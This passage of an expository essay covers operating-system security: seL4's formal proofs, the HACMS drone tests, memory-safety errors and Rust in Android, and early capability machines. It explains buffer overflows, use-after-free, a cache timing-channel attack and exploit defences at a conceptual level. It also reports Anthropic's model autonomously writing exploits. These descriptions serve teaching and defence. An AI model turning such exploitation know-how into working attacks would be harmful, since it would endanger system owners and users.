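Most operating systems run their file system, network software and device drivers (the programs that operate disks, cameras and so on) in the processor's privileged mode, where an error in any of them can break the whole machine. A microkernel leaves nearly all of this to ordinary programs. It divides up memory, switches the processor between threads (running sequences of instructions) and passes messages. A program that needs a file sends a message to a file server. seL4 belongs to the L4 family of microkernels, which Jochen Liedtke began in 1993. Heiser and Elphinstone (2016) quote his rule in *L4 Microkernels* that a feature may stay in the kernel only if moving it outside would prevent the system from doing something it must do.

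Microkernels were slow at first. In the early 1990s a single message took about 100 microseconds, and developers began moving services back into the kernel. Liedtke then showed that messages could be 10 to 20 times faster.

seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. In Multics the code that could break security came to about 54,000 lines, and Digital's VAX kernel had nearly 49,000 statements. The comparison flatters seL4 somewhat, because the Multics figure included files and logins, which a system built on seL4 must provide elsewhere. Klein and colleagues concede that the program that hands out memory, for example, is still part of the trusted computing base after it leaves the kernel. But people can then prove or test it separately, relying on what the kernel guarantees.

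A small kernel is easier to prove correct than its line count alone suggests. Much of the work concerns invariants, statements that hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, every pointer the kernel may use must lead to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and every operation has to preserve all of them, so adding a feature can mean redoing proofs about old ones. One late addition, a single-use right to reply to a message, changed less than 5 percent of the code. It broke several invariants about creating and deleting rights, and proving the kernel again took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original effort. Updating the proof for a new call that only combined existing ones took less than a person-week. In a kernel of 50,000 lines, far more features could interfere with each other in this way. Heiser and Elphinstone write that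 even 9,000 lines "pushed the limits of what was achievable".

The team also designed the kernel with the proof in mind. They wrote a new kernel because proving an existing L4 kernel correct seemed infeasible. They kept every driver except the timer driver out of the kernel, made it ignore interrupts except at a few chosen points, and proved it correct only for a single processor.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

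The proof connects three descriptions of seL4. The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how they differ:

| Description | Size | What the scheduler does |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | Runs any thread that is ready, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | Searches the queues from the highest priority down and runs the first ready thread |
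| C program | 8,700 lines of C | Does the same search with arrays and pointers |

The team wrote a prototype in Haskell, a high-level programming language, so that the kernel's designers could run their design on a simulator while the proof specialists worked on the same code.

A lower description *refines* a higher one if it can do only what the higher one allows. Suppose a drone has three threads. A radio program with priority 200 is waiting for a message, while a motor controller with priority 150 and a logger with priority 50 are both ready. The abstract specification allows the kernel to run the motor controller, the logger or the idle thread. The executable specification checks priority 200 first. Since the radio program is not ready, it takes that thread out of the queue and moves on to the motor controller. The abstract specification allows this choice, so the step passes. If the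 C programmer forgot to check whether a thread is ready, the C program would run the radio program, which neither specification allows, and nobody could complete the proof for that step.

To cover every situation, the team defined which states of two descriptions correspond. They then showed that whenever the lower description takes a step from a corresponding state, the higher one can take a step that leaves the two in corresponding states. They could check one operation at a time, as with Bell and LaPadula's theorem. They proved that the C program refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C program also refines the abstract specification.

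The proof allows user programs to do anything, so it covers malicious ones. If its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, loops forever or follows an invalid pointer, and no buffer overrun or malformed request from a user program can subvert it.

But refinement guarantees only what the abstract specification requires. A useless scheduler that always ran the idle thread would also refine that specification. The executable specification rules it out by fixing the order of priority. Klein and colleagues concede that such a proof shows only that the program has the same bugs as its specification. But they argue that people can check the abstract specification more easily, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third the size of the C program when both are written in the same notation.

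### What the proof cost and what it found

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design and testing | 2 |
| C program | 0.2 |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Proof tools, libraries and related research | 9 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C program refines the executable specification | under 3 |

The proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, or about 3.6 lines of C a day at 220 working days a year. Young and McHugh's specialists managed two to six lines a day in 1987, so proof had not become much faster per line. If effort grew only in proportion to size, proving the VAX kernel at the seL4 rate would have taken about 62 person-years.

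The improvement was that people could now prove faster kernels. In the 1970s the UCLA team had to simplify their kernel so much that it ran about ten times slower. seL4 passed a message in 224 processor cycles, while a commercial L4 kernel with a hand-written assembly routine took 206. The 2009 proof did not cover the fast routine used in that measurement, but the team later proved one.

Klein and colleagues expected that repeating the work on a new kernel would take six person-years of proof, or eight with the design and programming, about twice the estimated effort for an ordinary kernel of this size. They also cited an industry rule of thumb that certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria costs $10,000 a line, which would be $87 million for seL4. These comparisons come from the people who built the kernel, and the forecast assumes a team that already knows the method.

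Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had turned up 16 defects in the C program. Work on the proof exposed another 144. Most were simple, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the hardware used the value 255 to report "no interrupt", but one line of code checked for zero. The students were not a dedicated test team, so the ratio of nine to one probably overstates the advantage of proof over testing. The earlier design proof had led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of which corrected bugs. This strongly supports Peter Neumann, who valued design proofs for the flaws they uncovered. But Boyer and Moore were right too, because the 144 defects were still in the C program after the design proof.

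### Assumptions, and the proofs that removed some of them

In its 2009 proof, the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the kernel's management of caches were correct. (Caches are small, fast memories that hold recently used data.) The proof also left out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that the proofs and specifications had grown from 200,000 lines to 480,000. The proof no longer assumed that the compiler was correct, because an automatic check showed that the machine code matched the C program. This check would also catch a kernel built with Karger and Schell's corrupted compiler, because the machine code with the trap door would not match the source. The proof still relied on assumptions about the assembly code, the start-up code, the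 caches and the hardware.

The team also proved security properties of seL4, which controls access with capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that PSOS had used. In a suitably configured system, no program can ever gain more rights than the access policy predicts or change data that the policy does not let it change. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had shown that no method can settle such questions for every system, but their result did not rule out a proof for seL4.

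Secrecy was harder to prove because refinement does not preserve it. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a specification that requires a function to return any integer. A program that returns a secret number would satisfy it. Similarly, a scheduler could refine seL4's abstract specification while using a secret bit to choose whether to run the motor controller or the logger. The seL4 team therefore rewrote the specification to fix every choice that a program could observe, and gave each group of programs fixed time slots. They then proved that one group cannot learn another's data through anything the kernel stores, though this would not rule out leaks through timing.

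A spy program can use a timing channel in this way:

1. It fills a cache with its own data.
2. It waits while a Trojan horse in another group runs and pushes some of that data out.
3. It reads its data again and times each read. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the Trojan horse used, and the pattern carries the message.

*Time Protection* (2018) proposed that the kernel prevent this as it already prevents direct access to memory, and tested a version of seL4 that did so. The kernel divides the larger caches among the groups. When it switches groups, it wipes all the state stored in the processor core, then waits until a fixed time, because wiping takes longer when there is more to wipe. The Intel-type and Arm processors of the day could not wipe some of this state. Researchers at ETH Zürich, working with the UNSW group, later added an instruction to wipe it to an open-source processor,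 which required 0.4 percent more silicon.

Buckley and colleagues proved that the method works for any secure system whose mathematical model tracks every address that a group might touch, as long as the system and its hardware meet stated requirements. They assumed a single processor core and groups that never communicate. Connecting this result to seL4's own proofs, which were already more than a million lines long, has taken years. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) and the abstract of a September talk at the seL4 Summit (2026) both describe that work as still under way. The seL4 researchers thought in 2011 that such a proof was infeasible, so even a partial result is progress.

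Sison also points out nobody has proved that the abstract specification does what seL4's reference manual leads programmers to expect. For example, when a program waits for a signal, its call returns only after another program sends one. A proof about this call has to allow for everything the kernel does in between. Sison reports that such proofs are almost complete for a few cases.

### A drone and a helicopter

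DARPA, the Pentagon research agency formerly called ARPA, tested seL4 outside the laboratory in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The programme used a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by members of the seL4 team, reports that in 2013 hired attackers gained enough access to the original Little Bird to crash it or send it anywhere they liked.

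Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding. The helicopter's mission computer, which communicated with the ground and directed a separate flight computer, had run one large program on Linux. The engineers first moved the program and its copy of Linux into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This step added no security. They then split the program into several virtual machines that could exchange only certain messages. Finally, they rewrote the communication, encryption and mission software to run without Linux. They left the camera software in a Linux virtual machine that they expected to have flaws.

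Attackers from the research firm Draper and the security testers AIS tried to break into the quadcopter's software at the end of each 18-month phase. They had not succeeded by May 2016, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016). In February 2017 the rebuilt Little Bird flew in Arizona under attack. The attackers had all the code and documentation, and the researchers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. A USB stick plugged in during maintenance also introduced a virus. Some subsystems failed, but the flight was unaffected. DARPA (2025) adds that the two test pilots on board could not tell the difference, and that nobody has hacked the system since.

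A later demonstration at the hacker conference DEF CON compared two quadcopters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how attackers entered an ordinary one through its camera, overwrote its encryption keys and flew it to their base. The HACMS version resisted their attacks.

The Anderson panel had known of no attack team that failed, but this one did. The designers had said in advance what an attacker who controlled the camera could not do, and then gave the attackers control of it. That makes the team's failure much better evidence than a failure in an ordinary break-in test, which normally proves little.

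The seL4 team excluded radio jamming and assumed that the encryption was sound. Much of the new code also had no proof comparable to seL4's. DARPA writes that the quadcopter team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines "with formal methods", but much of the critical software was in Ivory, a language that guarantees robustness against crashes but not correct behaviour. Fisher, who had managed the programme, writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that researchers proved several properties of the whole system, including that it rejected unauthenticated messages. The seL4 team is more cautious and calls the link between the kernel's proofs and the overall security analysis informal.

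### Bugs in the assumptions

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three other verified products, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each a set of programs that cooperate across several computers. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. All of them came from violated assumptions. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, and some invalidated the proofs' guarantees. MIT's lecture notes on the paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, list what the proofs had relied on, including an unverified operating system, the correct use of the proof tools, and specifications that might promise too little or too much.

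The study is encouraging about proof, since the flaws it found lay outside what the proofs covered, but those flaws could still crash a server. It also suggests that testers can look for flaws in the assumptions that a proof forces its writers to state.

seL4 had a similar experience in 2026. Version 17.0.0 mainly repaired versions of the kernel that have no proof and those parts of the proved versions that the proofs do not cover. The release included security fixes, and the seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems.

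### Where verified software runs

The most widely used relatives of seL4 have no such proof. Heiser and Elphinstone report that other L4 kernels run on billions of devices, including Qualcomm's wireless modem chips and the security processors in Apple's phones. seL4 itself has been used in aerospace, autonomous aircraft and connected devices. Another verified program on the market is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output matches the source.

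New members joined the seL4 Foundation in 2026, but most are still at an early stage. Gapfruit, a Swiss company, is building systems for industrial controls and energy networks. Neutrality is building a cloud service that would keep customers' work separate, with a proof of that separation. The German institute Fraunhofer AISEC is exploring seL4 for embedded devices. The foundation publishes no count of installed systems.

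Each proof applies to one type of processor, so the proofs have also had to be extended to newer hardware. In 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 proof, completed the secrecy proof for 64-bit Arm chips. For RISC-V processors, it also proved a version of the kernel that can run critical and less critical tasks on one machine, which car makers need. That version has not yet been proved for 64-bit Arm.

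### Language models as proof writers

If the main obstacle is the work of writing proofs, software that writes them would remove much of it. Language models suit this work in one respect, because Isabelle rejects a faulty proof regardless of its source. People still have to check the statement being proved.

The results so far vary widely:

| Test | Models | Theorems or tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
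| seL4 theorems in Isabelle, February 2026 | AutoReal-Prover | 51.67% |
| System software in Rust, December 2025 | o4-mini | 17%, or 41% with specially built tools |
| The same | GPT-5 | 50%, or 56% with specially built tools |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% to 92% |
| 100 theorems in Coq, August 2026 | six models that anyone can download | 0% to 12% |

The seL4 figure comes from *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026). The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, but on a different sample of 340 theorems, so the comparison is only approximate. AutoReal-Prover did about as well on other Isabelle projects, at 53.88 percent. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two reasoning models that failed on a typical seL4 theorem. They identified the project but misapplied one of its standard proof methods, and several rounds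 of feedback from the checker did not help.

The Rust results come from *VeruSAGE-Bench* (December 2025), which tests models on proofs about programs in Rust, a language for system software. Anthropic's strongest models completed a large majority of the tasks without human help. o4-mini, an older and smaller model, completed only 20 percent, using a set of tools with which another older model had scored above 70 percent on an easier benchmark. Newer models may do better.

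*Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) tested six models on theorems in Coq, a proof checker like Isabelle. Each model had one attempt at each theorem, and three models proved none. This is a harsh test, since a person would normally correct a proof after seeing an error message.

Costs are harder to compare, because there is so far no good equivalent of seL4's figure of 11 person-years. *VeruSAGE-Bench* calls the price of the best models a concern. The Coq pilot gives a cost per proof for only three models, because the others completed no proofs.

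The success rates also overstate how much of that work a model could take over. The proofs of seL4 have been public since 2014, so models may have been trained on them. If a model proved half of a kernel's theorems, the kernel would still have no correctness proof, and people would have to prove the other half, which is probably harder. The models are also given statements that people have already worked out. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, 80 percent of the effort went into establishing invariants, and people had to think of each one before proving it.

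## Memory errors, a class of flaw with a known cure

The proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. A compiler for a suitable language can guarantee a much narrower property, memory safety, for programs of any length. A memory-safe program accesses only memory that belongs to it, and only while it is allowed to. Most system software is written in C and C++, which do not guarantee memory safety, and for many years the resulting errors caused most of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed.

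### Overflows and stale addresses

A buffer overflow is the overrun that PL/I helped prevent in Multics. Suppose a login program in C has an eight-byte buffer for a name, and the byte after it records whether the user is an administrator, with 0 meaning no. One user types ANNA and another types ANNABELLA.

| Byte | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 (administrator?) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
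| ANNA | A | N | N | A | end | | | | 0 |
| ANNABELLA | A | N | N | A | B | E | L | L | A |

1. The program copies the first eight letters of ANNABELLA into the buffer.
2. The copying routine has no record of where the buffer ends, so it puts the ninth letter in the next byte.
3. The computer stores the letter A as the number 65, so the ninth byte now holds 65.
4. The program later checks that byte, finds a number other than 0, and treats the user as an administrator.

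An attacker would choose the extra letters deliberately. A longer input may also overwrite the return address, which determines where the processor goes when the current routine ends. An attacker who controls that address can choose what code runs next. A routine that reads, rather than writes, past the end of a buffer discloses whatever is stored there.

Another error, use-after-free, occurs when a program releases memory for other uses but later uses the old address. The memory may by then hold something else, possibly data that an attacker supplied. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes a case from the company's Edge browser. The browser saved the address of a buffer that belonged to a web page's script, then ran more of the script to get another value. The script could release the buffer while it ran, but the browser went on using the old address.

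The engineers define *spatial* memory safety as keeping every access within bounds, and *temporal* memory safety as using an address only while it still points to valid memory. Overflows violate spatial safety, and use-after-free bugs violate temporal safety. A length check alone would not have prevented the Edge flaw, because the address was out of date.

### Known since 1972

The Anderson report described a copying routine that let a user overwrite part of an operating system, a flaw closely related to the buffer overflow. In an appendix to the second volume, Anderson noted that a user could put his own code in that space and seize control of the machine. He blamed the number of programmers, which he thought made it almost certain that somebody would leave out an important check.

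The same appendix shows that a partial cure was already on sale. The attackers of the Honeywell 635 considered writing past the end of an array before they found their FORTRAN jump statement. But FORTRAN checked array references at run time, at least in the main program. Using a subroutine might have avoided the check, but the operators had removed subroutines.

Other languages went further. PL/I protected strings in Multics. Lisp, which dates from the late 1950s, used garbage collection, in which supporting software finds and reclaims memory that nothing refers to any more. This prevents programmers from releasing memory too early.

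Meanwhile, the attack became common knowledge. The Morris worm spread across the internet in 1988 partly by exploiting an overflow. In 1996 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published a step-by-step tutorial on overflows, 24 years after the Anderson report.

### Why C won anyway

Bell Labs developed C in the early 1970s and rewrote Unix in it. Universities could get Unix cheaply, with its source code, and programmers could move C to a new type of computer fairly easily. Multics, by contrast, needed special hardware.

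C also suited people who wrote operating systems. Microsoft (2019) points out that C and C++ programs need very little supporting software and can run on a machine with no operating system. The programmer decides when to allocate memory and how much, and so can predict how the program will perform. Garbage collection takes away some of that control and may interrupt a program at an awkward moment.

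This explains the lack of temporal safety better than the lack of spatial safety, because checking an array index needs no garbage collector. Tony Hoare, who worked on an early Algol compiler, recalled in 1980 that his customers had refused an option to turn such checks off because they knew how often they made indexing errors. But C programs usually pass around an address without its length, so nobody could add the checks later without changing a great deal of existing code. The people who chose C also seldom bore the losses from the break-ins that followed.

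### Defences that leave the language alone

Manufacturers instead tried to make memory errors harder to exploit. The main defences each interrupt a particular step of an attack:

| Defence | How it works | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | The program puts a secret value in front of the return address and checks it before returning | Overruns that continue as far as the return address | Damage that stops short of the canary |
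| Non-executable memory | The processor refuses to run instructions from data areas | Instructions sent in as input | Fragments of the program's own code, run in an order the attacker chooses |
| Address randomisation | The system loads a program's parts at unpredictable addresses | Attacks that rely on knowing an address | A second flaw that reveals an address |
| Memory tagging | The processor compares a tag on each address with a tag on the memory | Most overruns into other blocks and most uses of stale addresses | Errors within one block, and tags that match by chance |

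Arm's version of memory tagging gives each 16-byte block one of 16 possible tags, so a stale address with a random tag has a one in 16 chance of matching. If the name buffer and the administrator byte in the example shared a block, ANNABELLA would still get administrator rights.

Attackers adapted because the error was still there, and when blocked at one step they could often take another route. Google (2024) acknowledges that these defences also place a recurring burden on products and their developers. It groups them with strategies that make exploits harder, which is probably the fairest description of what they achieve.

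Exploiting memory errors may now be getting easier. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, tested an AI model made by their employer, Anthropic. Without human help after the first instruction, the model wrote an attack on the FreeBSD operating system that joined 20 fragments of existing code. It also bypassed address randomisation in Linux. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed, an earlier Anthropic model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and the new one produced 181. These are the company's own results, but they suggest that a defence is worth less if it relies on attacks being laborious.

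### How many flaws are memory errors

Microsoft's engineers reported in 2019 that memory errors caused about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities the company listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. The share had stayed almost the same for over a decade, despite code review, training and automated analysis. US security agencies wrote in 2025 that it had since fallen to about 50 percent. Memory errors also made up 70 percent of serious security bugs in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, according to the security company ThreatDown.

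Android, Google's phone operating system, has changed the most. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. The number of memory errors fell from 223, according to The Hacker News (2025), to 36, which Google projected from the 27 found by September 2024. If the counts and percentages cover the same flaws, all other kinds rose from about 70 to about 114 while the total roughly halved, so the share fell both because there were fewer memory errors and because there were more flaws of other kinds.

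### Rust in Android

Google began moving new Android code into memory-safe languages around 2019. Java and Kotlin could not replace C and C++ in the lowest parts of the system, but Rust, first released in a stable version in 2015, could. Rust gives each piece of memory one owner and releases it when the owner is finished. Other parts of the program may borrow access, but the compiler rejects the program if a borrowed address could outlast the memory, or if one part could change the data while another still held its address. These rules would prevent the Edge flaw without a garbage collector. Rust also checks array indexes while the program runs.

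Programmers can suspend some of Rust's rules in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need to control hardware or call C code. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

The latest figures are in *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), which reports that memory errors had fallen below 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Google had about 5 million lines of Rust in the platform and had found one potential memory vulnerability in it, an overflow in image-reading software, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. The difference is about 5,000-fold, though Google claims only "more than 1000x".

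A rate based on one flaw is uncertain. By the usual statistics for rare events, the true rate could be as high as 1.1 flaws per million lines, which would still be about 900 times lower than for C and C++. Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, and engineers may have used it for easier jobs. Vander Stoep doesn't explain how Google calculated the C and C++ figure. Google was also measuring its own code while promoting Rust and helping to fund the foundation behind it. These problems make the exact ratio unreliable, but they seem too small to explain a difference of several hundred times.

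The unsafe blocks also had fewer known flaws than their size would suggest. They amount to about 200,000 lines, which would contain about 200 vulnerabilities at the C and C++ rate. Google found one overflow, which was in unsafe code but could not have been exploited on phones with Android's standard memory allocator. The allocator, an older kind of defence, puts inaccessible memory beside large blocks, so the overflow would have crashed the program.

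Vander Stoep also compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android developers, many of whom used both languages. Reviewers spent about 25 percent less time on the Rust changes, and developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Google did not assign the work at random, so differences between projects may explain some of the gap. Still, the results are evidence against the old assumption that safe code takes more work to produce.

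### Does old code need rewriting?

More than half of critical open-source projects use memory-unsafe languages, according to an American government report cited by Cybersecurity Dive. Rewriting all of them would be an enormous job. Google argues that most of it is unnecessary, because flaws are concentrated in new or recently changed code. In its model, the density of flaws falls exponentially with the age of the code:

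density after t years = original density × e^(−t/λ)

Here λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. Google's simulation uses 2.5 years, which means five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Google also gives a figure of 3.4 times from a 2022 study of open-source software, which implies an average lifetime of about 4.1 years.

If a system has 1,000 undiscovered memory errors and its developers write all new code in a safe language, 135 would remain after five years on the first figure and 294 on the second. After ten years, 18 or 87 would remain. In Google's simulation, memory vulnerabilities fell even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing. Google therefore concentrated on making Rust work smoothly with existing C++.

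But code doesn't improve just by getting older; people have to find and fix its flaws. The lifetimes in these studies cover only flaws that somebody found, so harder ones could survive much longer without showing up in the averages. Carlini and colleagues reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. They also found a 16-year-old overflow in FFmpeg, a widely used video program that had been tested with random files for years. The underlying mistake dated from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

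The exponential model allows for a few very old flaws, so these cases do not refute it, but they show that the rate of decay depends on how hard people look for flaws, and that effort has changed. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that one Chrome update fixed 433 flaws of all kinds, 401 of them found by Google's staff, against 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier. In November 2026 Google fixed an overflow in Android that could let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner touching anything. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that the flaw was in a C++ file with a 2017 copyright notice, though nobody has established when the flaw appeared.

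Writing new code in safe languages makes sense whatever the true rate of decay, but the case for leaving old code alone is weaker, especially for code that handles untrusted data. Google itself has made exceptions for such code, replacing Chromium's C++ software for reading PNG images, web fonts and JSON with Rust versions.

### What memory safety leaves unsolved

Rust's guarantee depends on the unsafe code underneath it. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers used an AI system to find memory errors in the library that comes with the language. A program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them. The library's developers had wrongly assumed that other code would never stop partway through, that users' code was correct, or that they could rely on the underlying system. Carlini and colleagues also found a memory error in a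 virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. This software separates customers' virtual machines in a data centre.

Many flaws don't involve memory. The same Anthropic model found weaknesses in encryption software and ways to bypass logins in web applications, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. In April 2026 Canonical, which develops Ubuntu Linux, disclosed 44 vulnerabilities in a Rust rewrite of the standard Unix command-line tools. Feedbagel's *44 CVEs in uutils* quotes an author noting that experienced programmers wrote the code and that Rust's compiler checks caught none of the flaws.

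The Rust consultancy corrode describes one in a tool that installs files. The tool deleted the old file at a given location and then created a new one there, looking up the location by name each time. Between the two steps, an attacker with access to a parent folder could make the name lead somewhere else, and the tool would write wherever the attacker chose, even though every memory access was valid. MIT researchers had found errors of the same kind in the Multics supervisor in 1973.

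## Capability machines from the Plessey 250 to the Intel 432

The Rust tool that installed files went wrong because it looked up the same name twice. Capabilities, the unforgeable tokens used in PSOS and seL4, make the second lookup unnecessary. A capability both identifies an object and grants rights to it, so a program holding one for a folder keeps using the same folder whatever happens to the folder's name. From the late 1960s, several teams built systems in which programs could reach memory, files or devices only through capabilities. By 1990, IBM was almost the only company still selling such a system.

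### Two ways to record a permission

Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984) surveys the early machines one by one. Its opening chapter, *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts*, uses two example users, Fred and Sandy. Fred might be allowed to read and write a file that Sandy may only read.

| Method | Where the system keeps the record | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Access list | with the file | Fred: read, write; Sandy: read |
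| Capabilities | with Fred | this file: read, write |
| | with Sandy | this file: read |

An access list is one column of the Anderson panel's matrix, and a user's capabilities are one row. With an access list, Sandy's program can name any file, and the system has to identify her and look her up on that file's list. With capabilities, her program asks to read the file given by, say, the third entry in her own list. The system checks only that entry, and her program cannot name a file for which she has no entry.

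Levy compares the two methods to a bank's safe deposit boxes. The bank can keep a list of people allowed to open Carla's box, or it can give her keys to lend to her friends. Keys are less trouble for everybody, but a friend can lend a key to somebody else or copy it before returning it. With a list, Carla can have a name removed at any time.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, who helped develop KeyKOS, published the best-known argument for capabilities in 1988. He described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the managers had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

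1. A user ran the compiler and typed the name of the billing file as the place to put debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing.
3. The system found that the compiler had the right to write in that directory, and allowed it.
4. The compiler overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to access the file, but the compiler had that right for a different purpose and used it on the user's behalf. Hardy called a program in this position a "confused deputy". The 1974 attack on Multics through an obsolete entry point worked in much the same way, with the supervisor as the deputy.

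The compiler could have checked the user's rights before every write. But every program with special rights would then have to do part of the operating system's job, and one forgotten check would be enough for an attacker. The rights could also change between the check and the write.

With capabilities, the user has to hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. She has none for the billing file, so she cannot direct output there. The compiler holds its own capability for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. Each write therefore relies on a specific capability, and nobody has to remember to add a separate check. The protection fails if the compiler accepts typed names and looks them up with its own capability for the whole directory, because a user can then make it overwrite the billing file by typing that file's name.

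### Making capabilities unforgeable

A computer stores a capability as a string of bits. If a program could write those bits, it could give itself any right to any object. Levy's *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* compares two ways designers found to prevent this.

Most capability machines kept capabilities in separate memory segments, usually called C-lists. Ordinary instructions could not write to these segments, and a few special instructions copied capabilities in and out. This needed little extra hardware, but a programmer could not store a customer's name and a capability for the customer's file in the same record.

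The alternative was to tag memory. On IBM's System/38, each 32-bit word had an extra tag bit that ordinary programs could not set. A capability filled four words, and the processor accepted it only if all four tags were on. The capability also had to start at a multiple of 16 bytes, because otherwise a program could have combined the last two words of one capability with the first two of the next, and all four tags would still have been on.

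Tags let programs mix capabilities and data, but they take up one extra bit for every 32, or about 3 percent more memory. Finding every capability for an object also means searching all of memory, not just the C-lists. Robert Fabry, who had worked on an early capability machine at the University of Chicago, predicted in 1974 that tagging would prevail in the long run, but ten years later Levy found that C-lists still dominated.

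### From MIT to the telephone exchange

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for an operating system that existed only on paper. Levy's *Early Capability Architectures* describes the design's most influential feature, the protected procedure. For example, Fred can give Sandy a capability that lets her start his program but not look inside it. While it runs, the program uses Fred's list of capabilities plus any that Sandy passes to it. Sandy cannot reach Fred's files directly, and the program can reach only those of her files that she gives it capabilities for.

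Protected procedures made a privileged mode unnecessary, because each part of the operating system could be a protected procedure that held only the capabilities it needed.

MIT students used a small system based on the design until the mid-1970s. The Chicago project, which began in 1967, put capabilities into the hardware but never finished its machine. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University had visited Chicago, and he sent a draft of his book on time-sharing to Jack Cotton at Plessey, a British electronics company. Cotton added capabilities to a computer that Plessey was already designing.

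The Plessey System 250 was the first working computer with capability addressing and the first to be sold. Plessey designed it to control telephone exchanges and aimed for an average of 50 years between failures. According to Levy's *The Plessey System 250*, the designers used capabilities mainly to contain faults. Up to eight processors shared one memory, and a faulty program or processor could damage only the segments for which it held capabilities.

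A program had to load a capability into one of eight special registers before it could use a segment. The processor then checked every access much as Multics did with its descriptors. The design leaked access, though, because five of the registers kept their contents when one procedure called another. The called procedure could use any capabilities its caller had left there. Clearing the registers would have taken time, and Plessey left the job to programmers.

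The 250 also had to deal with stale references, which cause use-after-free errors in C. Each capability in memory held the number of an entry in a central table. If the system reused an entry while old capabilities still pointed to it, their holders could open somebody else's segment. A background program searched for leftover capabilities before the system reused an entry. British military communications systems still used the 250 in 1984. Levy attributes its success to a narrow purpose and a few simple mechanisms.

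### Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon

Wilkes and Roger Needham began the CAP computer at Cambridge in 1970, and it was running by 1976. Its programs formed a tree. Without help from the operating system, each program could create others beneath it and control what they could access. This was safe because a program's capabilities pointed to its parent's capabilities rather than directly to memory, and so on up to a master program at the top. No parent could therefore grant more access than it had.

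The arrangement was slow. Levy's *The Cambridge CAP Computer* counts four extra memory references for each word that a user's program read, unless special hardware had saved the result of an earlier lookup. Programs also found it hard to pass capabilities to each other, because each capability had meaning only within its own program's list. The designers later decided they had greatly overemphasised the tree, and used only two levels of it. But Cambridge had built a complete system, with compilers and files, and its researchers used it for years as an ordinary computer.

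Hydra, begun at Carnegie Mellon University in 1971, was an operating system that enforced capabilities in software. It extended them from memory to any kind of object a programmer defined. A calendar program, for instance, could give Fred a restricted capability that identified his calendar and proved that he owned it, but did not let him read or change the data directly. When Fred passed the capability back with a request, the program could "amplify" it into one with full rights. This let the program keep its data in order while Fred decided who else could use the calendar.

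Hydra also avoided stale capabilities by never reusing an identifier. Its identifiers were 64 bits long, so a system creating 100 objects every millisecond would take about 5.8 million years to run out of them. Hydra remained a research system, but *Capabilities Revisited* (Neumann and Watson, 2010) places it at the start of a line of microkernels that leads to Mach, which Apple used in its Mac operating system.

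### IBM's System/38

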